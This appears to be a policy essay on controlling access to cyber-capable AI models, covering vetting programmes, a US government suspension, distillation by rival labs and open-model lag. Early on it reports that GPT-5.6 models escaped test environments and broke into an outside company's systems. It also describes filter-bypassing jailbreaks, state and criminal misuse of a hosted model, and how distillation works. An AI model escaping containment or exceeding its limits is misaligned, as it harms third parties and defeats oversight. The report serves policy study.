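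TechCrunch put the cost of the Linux project at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each of the 948 flaws. An intelligence agency could afford this far more easily than a volunteer could. Doubling the price of each request would raise the cost to about $2,500 per flaw, which an extortion gang could probably recover from one victim. A higher price would therefore exclude poor defenders before it deterred serious attackers. OpenAI is instead lowering the price for customers it trusts, by backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources.

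The programme's other controls concern who is using an account. OpenAI requires identity checks, continuous monitoring and a binding agreement. Since September, every Daybreak user has also needed a hardware security key, a small device that confirms a login. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from networks that OpenAI has approved. The key and network requirements make a stolen password of little use on its own.

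OpenAI also has to keep the model itself from exceeding its limits. During the summer, its GPT-5.6 models escaped from test environments and broke into an outside company's systems, which customer vetting could not have prevented. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits that researchers set, and tested it with a simulation modelled on that incident. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber exceeded its limits in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. The improvement is large if the tests resemble real work, but a customer who runs thousands of agents against live systems could still see an occasional violation.

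### Misuse of a hosted model

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic had detected the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days or so it investigated, closed the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations.

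Hosting alone did not prevent the attack, but it let Anthropic find and close the attackers' accounts, as OpenAI had done with state-linked hackers. It also let Anthropic warn victims who might otherwise have had to discover the intrusions themselves.

Anthropic intervened after some of the break-ins, and closing an account does not recover stolen documents. The group could also continue with another model or its own staff. The case can't show how often Anthropic catches such groups, because a provider can report only the campaigns it has noticed.

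Criminals as well as state spies misused Claude in 2025. In August, Anthropic described one criminal who used it to steal data and set ransom demands, and another with little technical skill who used it to build and sell ransomware, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. The second case is stronger evidence that a restriction could reduce crime, because someone who couldn't write the software without help may have no good substitute for a lost account, while a government can pay experts instead.

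### Keeping records of unrepaired flaws

Anthropic requires customers in its verification programme to accept data retention, so that it can look for misuse in their past requests and the answers they received. Human reviewers may read requests that its automatic systems flag. In Anthropic's test, its filters blocked nothing for Red Team customers, so for operations like those in the benchmark, the retained records may be Anthropic's main way to discover that it has approved the wrong person.

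Security teams have unusually good reasons to dislike this arrangement. Suppose a bank asks Claude to confirm a flaw in its payment system, and Anthropic keeps the conversation for its usual 30 days. The record describes a working way into the bank until the flaw is repaired, so it is dangerous for a third of that time if the repair takes ten days, and for all of it if the repair takes three months. Such records from thousands of customers would be very attractive to a thief.

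Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data on cloud systems they control, under an arrangement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Organisations that are already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos may also keep that exemption when they use the verification programme for work on their own systems. The exemption protects their secrets but removes much of the evidence if an employee misuses the model. It is therefore safest for organisations that keep good records of their own and would hand them over after an incident.

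LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the programme as giving specialists fewer filters in exchange for closer monitoring. This is a fair exchange for many companies, but a law firm's testers may be unable to accept the monitoring because they handle other people's confidential files.

### Other costs to defenders

Cautious filters interrupt people whose work has little to do with hacking. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a programmer describes asking Claude Code for interesting ways to use new configuration options in git, a tool that tracks changes to code. Anthropic's filter blocked the question as a violation of its usage policy. Security professionals fare worse. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, August 2026) reported that many had been experiencing high refusal rates across the leading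 models. Approval reduces the problem but doesn't end it, since Anthropic warns members that they may still be blocked when doing work their tier allows.

Approval delays matter most in an emergency. A company that discovers an intruder cannot wait two days for Defense Access, let alone several weeks for Red Team Access. Customers who use Mythos through an outside cloud provider wait about five more business days after approval. Companies that might need the tools should apply before anything goes wrong, but small organisations are the least likely to plan that far ahead. Anthropic partly makes up for the longer Red Team reviews by giving applicants Defense Access in the meantime if they qualify.

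Many small organisations buy security from a specialist firm, so the rules on serving clients affect these organisations as much as the firm. Anthropic's approval normally covers only work on the customer's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission for each service it sells, and usually only its own staff may operate the model. Its clients then receive a finished report or repaired code and never see the raw output. By December Anthropic was also accepting applications for products that clients can use without directing the model, provided that the work was defensive and data was retained. It did not yet allow products in which clients write their own prompts.

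Anthropic sets these limits for the same reason that OpenAI controls resellers, which is that it vets the firm but not the firm's customers. A report on one company's website is much harder to use against someone else than the model that produced it. But a small hospital may get a consultant's report once a year instead of running an automated scanner every night. OpenAI has moved faster, and since June its partner programme has let approved security companies build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into products and services for their customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

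Individuals have the fewest options. Independent researchers and bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws in return for rewards, can apply to Anthropic only for Defense Access. A freelance tester with a signed contract and ten years of experience can't get Red Team Access, and registering a company wouldn't be enough, because the route for small firms without other proof requires two certified testers. Anthropic has some reason for this rule, since an organisation can supervise its staff, revoke their access and suffer lasting damage if they commit a crime, while an individual has nobody to check on them. Still, independent researchers often find flaws that large security teams have overlooked, and attackers can work alone without this restriction.

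A provider such as Anthropic could approve freelance testers for one job at a time. The company commissioning the test would confirm that it has hired the freelancer, name the systems involved and set an end date. The provider could then block requests about any other target. This would cost more to administer than a yearly approval, but it would check that the systems' owner has given permission, which makes the work legitimate.

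Ji raises a broader objection to these programmes in IT Brew. Cybersecurity partnerships have traditionally joined governments and companies, but Anthropic and OpenAI now set the terms and decide whom to invite, and she asks whether they should be in charge. The two companies know their models best and can change the rules quickly. But a defender rejected by both companies has no independent body to appeal to, and an attacker may later exploit a flaw the defender would have found.

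## When a government approves the customers

A provider can turn away any customer of a hosted model, and a government with authority over the provider can order it to do so. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of a new model to a short list of customers. For a few weeks, US officials made the final decision on who could use three of the world's most capable models.

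### June 2026

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which have especially advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models qualify. A developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The original draft had asked for up to 90 days, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). The order states that this part of it does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

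A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong filters and Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. On 12 June, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the US. This included its own foreign employees. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

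The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night, even though Lutnick had not told it to cut off Americans. Its older models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It dropped Mythos's licence requirement for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable remained under the original restriction.

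On the same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and limited it to a small group of partners at the government's request. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that roughly 20 customers had approval and that OpenAI named none of them. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. Bloomberg reported that officials were approving access customer by customer (The Next Web, 2026).

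The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. OpenAI released Sol more widely on 9 July, after the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated it, according to Quartz (2026).

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public | A few Glasswing partners | Unreleased |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Unreleased |
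| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations | About 20 approved customers |
| 1 July | Public | Approved US organisations | About 20 approved customers |
| 9 July | Public | Approved US organisations | Wider release |

Fable was unavailable for 19 days, and Sol's restricted preview lasted 13. The delay to Sol did less damage because no customer had yet built anything on it, which is a good argument for reviewing models before release. But an earlier review does not guarantee that a government won't intervene after release. Anthropic had worked with US officials to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and the letter still came three days after the launch.

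### Withdrawing a hosted model

Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours because every request went through its service. If it had published the weights, the government could have ordered it to take down the file, but every copy already downloaded would have kept working. Hosting the model also let Anthropic add a new classifier before restoring access. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocked the technique behind the government's concern in more than 99% of cases.

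The same control leaves customers dependent on decisions they cannot contest. They had no warning on 12 June, and some may not have known they were using Fable. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected companies, notes that sales platforms and coding tools can send requests to a model in the background, and that some switch to the newest model automatically. Customers could use Claude Opus 4.8 instead, but a company might first have to check its data rules and its promises to clients. The suspension would not have affected a company running a downloaded model on its own servers.

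Nationality restrictions are especially hard for a hosted service to enforce. An internet address suggests where someone is, and a payment card suggests where they bank, but neither shows their citizenship. To exclude foreigners, Anthropic would have had to check every user's papers, including those of Americans. Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Even with 100 million users, a check with a 1% error rate would wrongly admit or exclude a million people.

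Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to apply the directive exactly as written, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a hospital engineer in Toronto lost access. It works better to vet organisations, and Lutnick's second letter moved in that direction by letting foreign employees of approved organisations use Mythos.

### Is an answer an export?

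Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that particular exports need a licence because they might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks Mythos's reported capabilities give that fear some factual basis, but says a worldwide licence requirement covering every foreign person is unprecedented.

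Both powers apply only if giving someone access to a hosted model counts as exporting it. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Releasing a model's weights would probably qualify, but Fable's users never receive the weights. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

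The government could reply that access to Fable slowly transfers the technology, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on enough of Fable's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this, because the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available, and that exemption could also cover published weights. On this reading, export law is poorly suited to controlling access to either Fable or published weights.

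No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive cancelled. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the company dropped the case after access returned. The Commerce Department never had to defend its theory and could use it again.

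### The security case and Stamos's objection

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He said CAISI carries out such assessments, but the government has not published one for Fable.

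The administration's concern seemed reasonable. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself would give only to selected partners. Someone who had found one gap in these safeguards might find a wider one, and nobody can undo a break-in. Officials also presented the suspension as temporary. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would return as soon as possible, according to InfoQ (2026). The concern about safeguards also explains why Mythos, the less filtered model, came back first, since the government knew who would be using it, while anyone could sign up for Fable.

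Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford and an executive at the security company Corridor, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He found no risks beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, already pose. He also said that almost nobody in the industry believed the action had a factual basis, O'Brien reports. Anthropic's own tests support his finding about the risks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other researchers who have the Amazon report could repeat the tests.

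If these findings are right, what the Amazon researchers obtained from Fable carried almost no marginal risk. It is less certain what a more persistent attacker could have obtained with the same technique. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos's special abilities. CAISI could have checked this by testing whether the technique got Fable to exploit flaws that Mythos can exploit and older models cannot. If Fable had exploited even a few, the suspension would look justified. Attackers would have learned little if CAISI had published the number of flaws Fable exploited.

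The repair probably did more to reassure officials than to stop attackers. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks routine defensive work that other models will still do, and interrupts harmless coding more often than before.

OpenAI objected more to the process than to the evidence. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of government approval should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from businesses, security teams and partners abroad. It agreed to the preview as the quickest route to a wider release. OpenAI loses sales when it has only 20 customers, but its point about security teams still holds, because a head start helps defenders only if enough of them can use it.

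### The rules since June

Participation in the June framework is still officially voluntary. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order. A developer that declines the review therefore risks a letter like the one Anthropic received.

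The White House briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on its AI model evaluation framework on 4 August but did not plan to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The framework reportedly covers closed-source models that are state of the art and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Fortune that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk" (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). A small developer therefore cannot tell whether the framework applies to its next model.

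Exempting open models is odd on safety grounds, because the government would review models that a provider can still withdraw and skip those that nobody can recall. The exemption does not reassure open-source developers, who fear that customers will come to prefer government-approved closed models.

In practice, Anthropic soon regained control over most of its releases. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September the company offered Fable 5.1 to everyone and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners. However, the company and the government now jointly review applicants for its highest security tier.

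The Commerce Department has since restricted remote access in a more orderly way. A rule in force since 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule covers computing power, not the use of a finished model like Fable. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the licence applies to the chips, which avoids the question of whether access is itself an export. The department published the text, stated the threshold as a number and invited comments for 60 days. Data centres that already served these companies got 90 days to obtain licences (Dechert, *New AI Export Controls*, 2026), whereas Anthropic got no time.

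### Governments, firms and researchers abroad

At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that if the US could cut off access to its AI models overnight, it would damage American AI companies as well as the economies that build on those models. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were at the lunch where he said it.

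Foreign governments also lose the ability to check a model for themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but under the directive its foreign staff could not have continued without a US licence. When Mythos became partly available again, access went to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, while Glasswing's partners in other countries had to wait.

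The restriction applied inside American universities and companies too. A doctoral student from India working in California could not lawfully have used Fable, even if Anthropic had kept it running for US citizens. The directive also denied Anthropic's own foreign employees access to Fable until 30 June, and some of them may have been able to help repair the filter.

Foreign companies can protect themselves by keeping a downloadable model in reserve. The Chinese company Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, in mid-June, and CAISI judged it to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Using it carries legal risks, since a company subject to US export rules can break them through its dealings with a Chinese developer. But companies that have lost a model overnight have good reason to prepare for the next time. The US government can no longer cut off those that move to a downloaded model,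 so using this power weakens it.

### Who should decide

Some participants in the 2018 Oxford workshop feared concentration of power more than any other threat from AI. Shevlane replied that publishing a model gives nobody a say in how others use it, and that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for hosted access. What happened in June 2026 is a useful test of that argument.

Shevlane is right about the risk of publishing weights. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, a hospital could not have stopped a criminal gang from using them. But the hospital could also have kept its own copy, whatever Lutnick decided. Shevlane gives too little consideration to how open weights protect people from being cut off.

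His hope for public rules was even further from being met in June. An official made the decision, but in a private letter with no published standard behind it, so putting a government in charge did not by itself create a rule that people could read or challenge. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter and said that the law did not require them to. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bipartisan AI bill, complained that "appointees in Washington" were choosing who got access, company by company.

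The secrecy matters more because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a national security risk after it objected to some military uses of AI, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic was suing. No public evidence shows that this dispute led to the directive, and OpenAI faced restrictions without such a dispute. But without written reasons, outsiders cannot rule out a connection. Trump has also suggested that the government might own stakes in leading AI companies, in which case it could profit from switching off a competitor's service.

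| Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | Knows the model and can act within hours | Loses sales when it restricts access, and judges its own mistakes |
| A government, by private letter | Can act on secret intelligence | Can favour or punish companies without explaining why |
| An independent body | Has less to gain from sales or politics | Needs expert staff and access to secret evidence |
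| Published rules with a right of appeal | Customers can plan, and someone can correct mistakes | May fail to anticipate a new danger, and appeals take time |

A workable system would combine these. Providers are best placed to handle ordinary applications, because thousands of organisations need an answer and officials approved only about 20 for Sol. The government needs an emergency power, since a provider earns money for as long as a dangerous model stays online and may not know what intelligence agencies know. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law.

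An emergency order could expire after 14 days unless an independent body renewed it. Under this rule, the body would have had to decide on Fable by June 26 and give its reasons. Its members would need security clearances to see the evidence, and could publish a summary. CAISI has the right expertise but could not do this now, because it is part of the department that sent the letter.

Appeals would also have to be much faster than an ordinary lawsuit. Legion sued 11 days after the directive, and the government lifted the controls a week later. A short restriction can easily end before a judge considers it, so a tribunal should be able to rule on one that is already over. Otherwise the government can repeat its mistake with the next model. Customers as well as providers need the right to appeal, because a provider negotiating over its next release may prefer not to appeal.

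The rules also need a threshold for withdrawing a model. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. The scale rates a technique by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it requires and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account of the tests, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. Companies have an interest in a scale that rarely leads to a withdrawal, so an independent body should set the final threshold. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. That is fair in general, but a threshold would also help his own bureau show that it treats Anthropic and OpenAI alike.

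If officials help choose the first customers for a model, they should publish the criteria and let others apply. A security company that was not among Sol's first customers could not tell whether the government had rejected it or never considered it. The criteria should cover what an organisation does and how well it controls access, with extra checks where a hostile government could force it to share the model. In June, a blanket exclusion of foreigners ended up excluding Americans too, although such a rule is simpler to write.

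## Copying by paying customers and rival open models

A restriction on a hosted model can stop working even if nobody steals the weights. Customers can train their own model on the hosted model's answers, and rival developers can build an equally capable model independently. If either group publishes its model, people the provider refused can download it as a substitute.

### How answers become training data

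Distillation means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. A developer writes many prompts that require one skill, such as fixing faulty programs, and records the existing model's answers. The developer then discards the poor answers, perhaps by running each fixed program to see whether it works, and trains the new model to predict the ones that remain. Answers that include the reasoning behind a solution are especially useful, because the new model can learn the steps as well as the result.

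The existing model can also grade each of the new model's attempts against a list of criteria. Training then makes the new model more likely to produce attempts like the highly graded ones. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

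A quota on each account does little to stop a buyer who controls thousands of accounts, because the buyer can open twice as many if the provider halves the quota. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 involved about 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its answer) across roughly 24,000 accounts, or fewer than 700 per account. Spread over three months, that would be about seven a day, and an honest programmer may send more than that in a morning.

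Making accounts more expensive doesn't help much either. A price of $5 per account can make a mass phishing scam unprofitable, but 24,000 accounts at that price cost only $120,000, which an AI company can easily afford.

### The February 2026 accusations

On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted, according to Anthropic |
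|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, vision, use of software tools |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the developers got access through resellers. One reseller's network controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' prompts with other customers' requests. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it.

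Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses and technical data attached to the requests. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign in progress. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic also says that other companies saw the same actors on their own services. But its announcement describes the evidence without reproducing the account records, so outsiders must take the attribution largely on trust. Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion, since it used the case to argue for limits on chip exports to China. The use of false accounts is easier to condemn than the training itself, and Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, placed the accusation in a long-running debate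 over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

Other providers have reported similar behaviour. Google said one actor prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times to learn how it reasons, according to Fast Company Middle East.

In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of copying Claude and attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). That is about nine times the February total for all three companies. Copying may have grown, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting it. Some of the companies had reportedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers. Quotas can't prevent this, because the people in those conversations were using Claude normally.

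US officials have since made similar accusations. In April Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, accused China of stealing American AI companies' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* reported that by mid-November the government had not punished any Chinese AI company for the alleged theft.

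### Anthropic's defences

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by about 90% to 99%. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes several of these methods. Customers can no longer edit a conversation's history in ways that help them extract Claude's reasoning, and older Claude models can't read the reasoning of newer ones. A two-stage detector looks for bulk copying. Anthropic then gradually lowers the suspect's quota, closes accounts, and charges for some malicious requests even when they return nothing usable.

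The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports a fall in the reasoning that distillers extract. Anthropic can hide that reasoning, but it has to show customers the final answers, which a rival can still train on. The real fall may also be smaller, because Anthropic can't count copying it fails to recognise.

Whether a 90% cut is enough depends on how much data a copier needs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, and estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. A 90% cut would have left MiniMax with 10 billion tokens, still more than twice that amount, while a 99% cut would have left only 1 billion. The two ends of Anthropic's range could have very different effects.

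Anthropic says the detector's false positive rate is below 0.1%. If that rate applies to individual requests, 10 million honest requests a day could produce up to 10,000 mistaken flags. According to Zhou, Anthropic acknowledges that its defences reduce its revenue, take engineering time and may disrupt legitimate customers.

Some of those customers had already complained in June. Users could not see Fable 5's safeguards against suspected distillation, so a researcher comparing models could not tell whether a safeguard had altered an answer. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong trade-off" and began telling users when it sent a flagged request to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, according to WinBuzzer (2026).

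One company's defences may just move the copying to other providers. Anthropic has asked other providers and cloud companies to adopt similar measures. Resellers find it harder to open thousands of accounts with a vetted service, because each account needs an identity check.

### What a copied model inherits

Distillation transfers some abilities better than others. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on AIME, a hard math competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 28.9%, but on MATH, an easier set of problems, it scored 83.9% to R1's 97.3%. A small copy can therefore look close to the original on easier work but fail at the hard tasks that justified a restriction.

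Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer approach a leading model's broad abilities with several times less computing power. It doubts that the saving is as much as tenfold, whereas Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Distilled models tend to recall fewer facts, and developers may tune them to do well on particular tests. Even with distillation, a developer that wants a strong reasoning model will probably still need to train it by trial and error.

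Anthropic warns that illicit copies of its models are unlikely to keep its safeguards. Copies certainly lose the classifiers, identity checks and account bans, which don't appear in the model's answers. Caution trained into the model could carry over if the copier trains on its refusals, but the copier can delete those from the data.

However, classifiers also keep some dangerous material out of the copy. If a provider blocks every request for a working exploit, no exploits end up in the training data. The copier may still acquire general coding skill and develop the dangerous ability from there, but that takes more work. The Decoder suggests that distillation may help explain why Kimi K3, a Moonshot model released in July, is so far behind the leading US models at exploiting flaws. Blocked answers may be one reason.

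Copying also does not fully explain the success of Chinese models. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3, the open-weight model it announced in August. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters's request for comment. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says the simplest explanation is that Z.ai is very good at building models, having started on the series that led to GLM-5.3 before most competitors. Both accounts could be true, but if Z.ai's own skill contributed most, blocking distillation would only slightly delay its next model.

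### Falling costs and later developers

Other groups replicated GPT-2 within months without access to its weights. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this should keep happening. Chips get cheaper for the same performance, and better methods need fewer calculations to train an equally good model, so the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls and more developers can afford it each year. They call this the access effect.

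The same savings help the largest developers, which can spend them on a better model. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this the performance effect. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train today, and the cost falls by two-thirds every year. A developer with $10 million can afford to train it in a little over two years. By then, a developer that still spends $100 million can train a model that would cost about $1 billion today, so the smaller developer gains the old ability but remains just as far behind.

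A real comparison suggests that the cost can fall much faster. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5, and it scores 148 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about one-eleventh as much computing to train, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Better methods and distillation may each account for part of the saving.

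According to this argument, a few large developers usually discover a dangerous ability first, so they can test for it and warn others before it spreads. This early warning gives less protection against specialised models such as biological design tools, because many of them need only modest computing power and a small laboratory could be the first to build a dangerous one.

### How far behind open models are

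In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open model and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. It then averaged the gaps.

The estimated lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculated its scores many times using random samples of the underlying test results. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. When it required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The true lag may be even longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

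The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from beginner level to work that normally requires a decade of experience. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

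AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a model released seven months before it, so its lag on this test exceeded AISI's headline range of four to seven months. The network had no defenders or alarms, and AISI treats this test as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

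| Test | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index, October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI says its results don't support conclusions about other abilities. Hacking relies heavily on coding, and many developers train their models hard on coding because customers pay for it. Software can also check whether an exploit works. An ability that depends on scarce laboratory data could take much longer to spread. The lag can differ even for a harmless skill, such as interpreting photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, where open models trailed by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

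These numbers describe the past, too. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes how long ago closed models had the ability an open model has now from how long the open model will take to match today's best, which is a forecast. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. A developer that restricts a model after such a jump may have more than seven months before open models catch up.

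### Newer open models

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out after AISI's tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) said the two could do much of the coding work that customers pay Anthropic for.

Results on hacking are more mixed. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest leading models. But The Decoder reports that it did better than GLM-5.2 and helped with attacks without refusing.

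Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of developing exploits, it came third behind them, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws, so its CyberGym score may overstate its wider ability. On Epoch AI's broader hacking index, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in October. By then open models had clearly become more dangerous, but closed models had improved too.

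Price matters as well as ability. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could run V4-Pro about 70 times. Repeated runs may make up for using a weaker model when the attacker needs only one success, but not when every run fails at the same step.

### What a few months can buy

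Defenders who get a head start in finding software flaws must also use it to repair them and distribute the repairs. The time left for searching is:

useful search time = open-weight lag − time to patch − time to install

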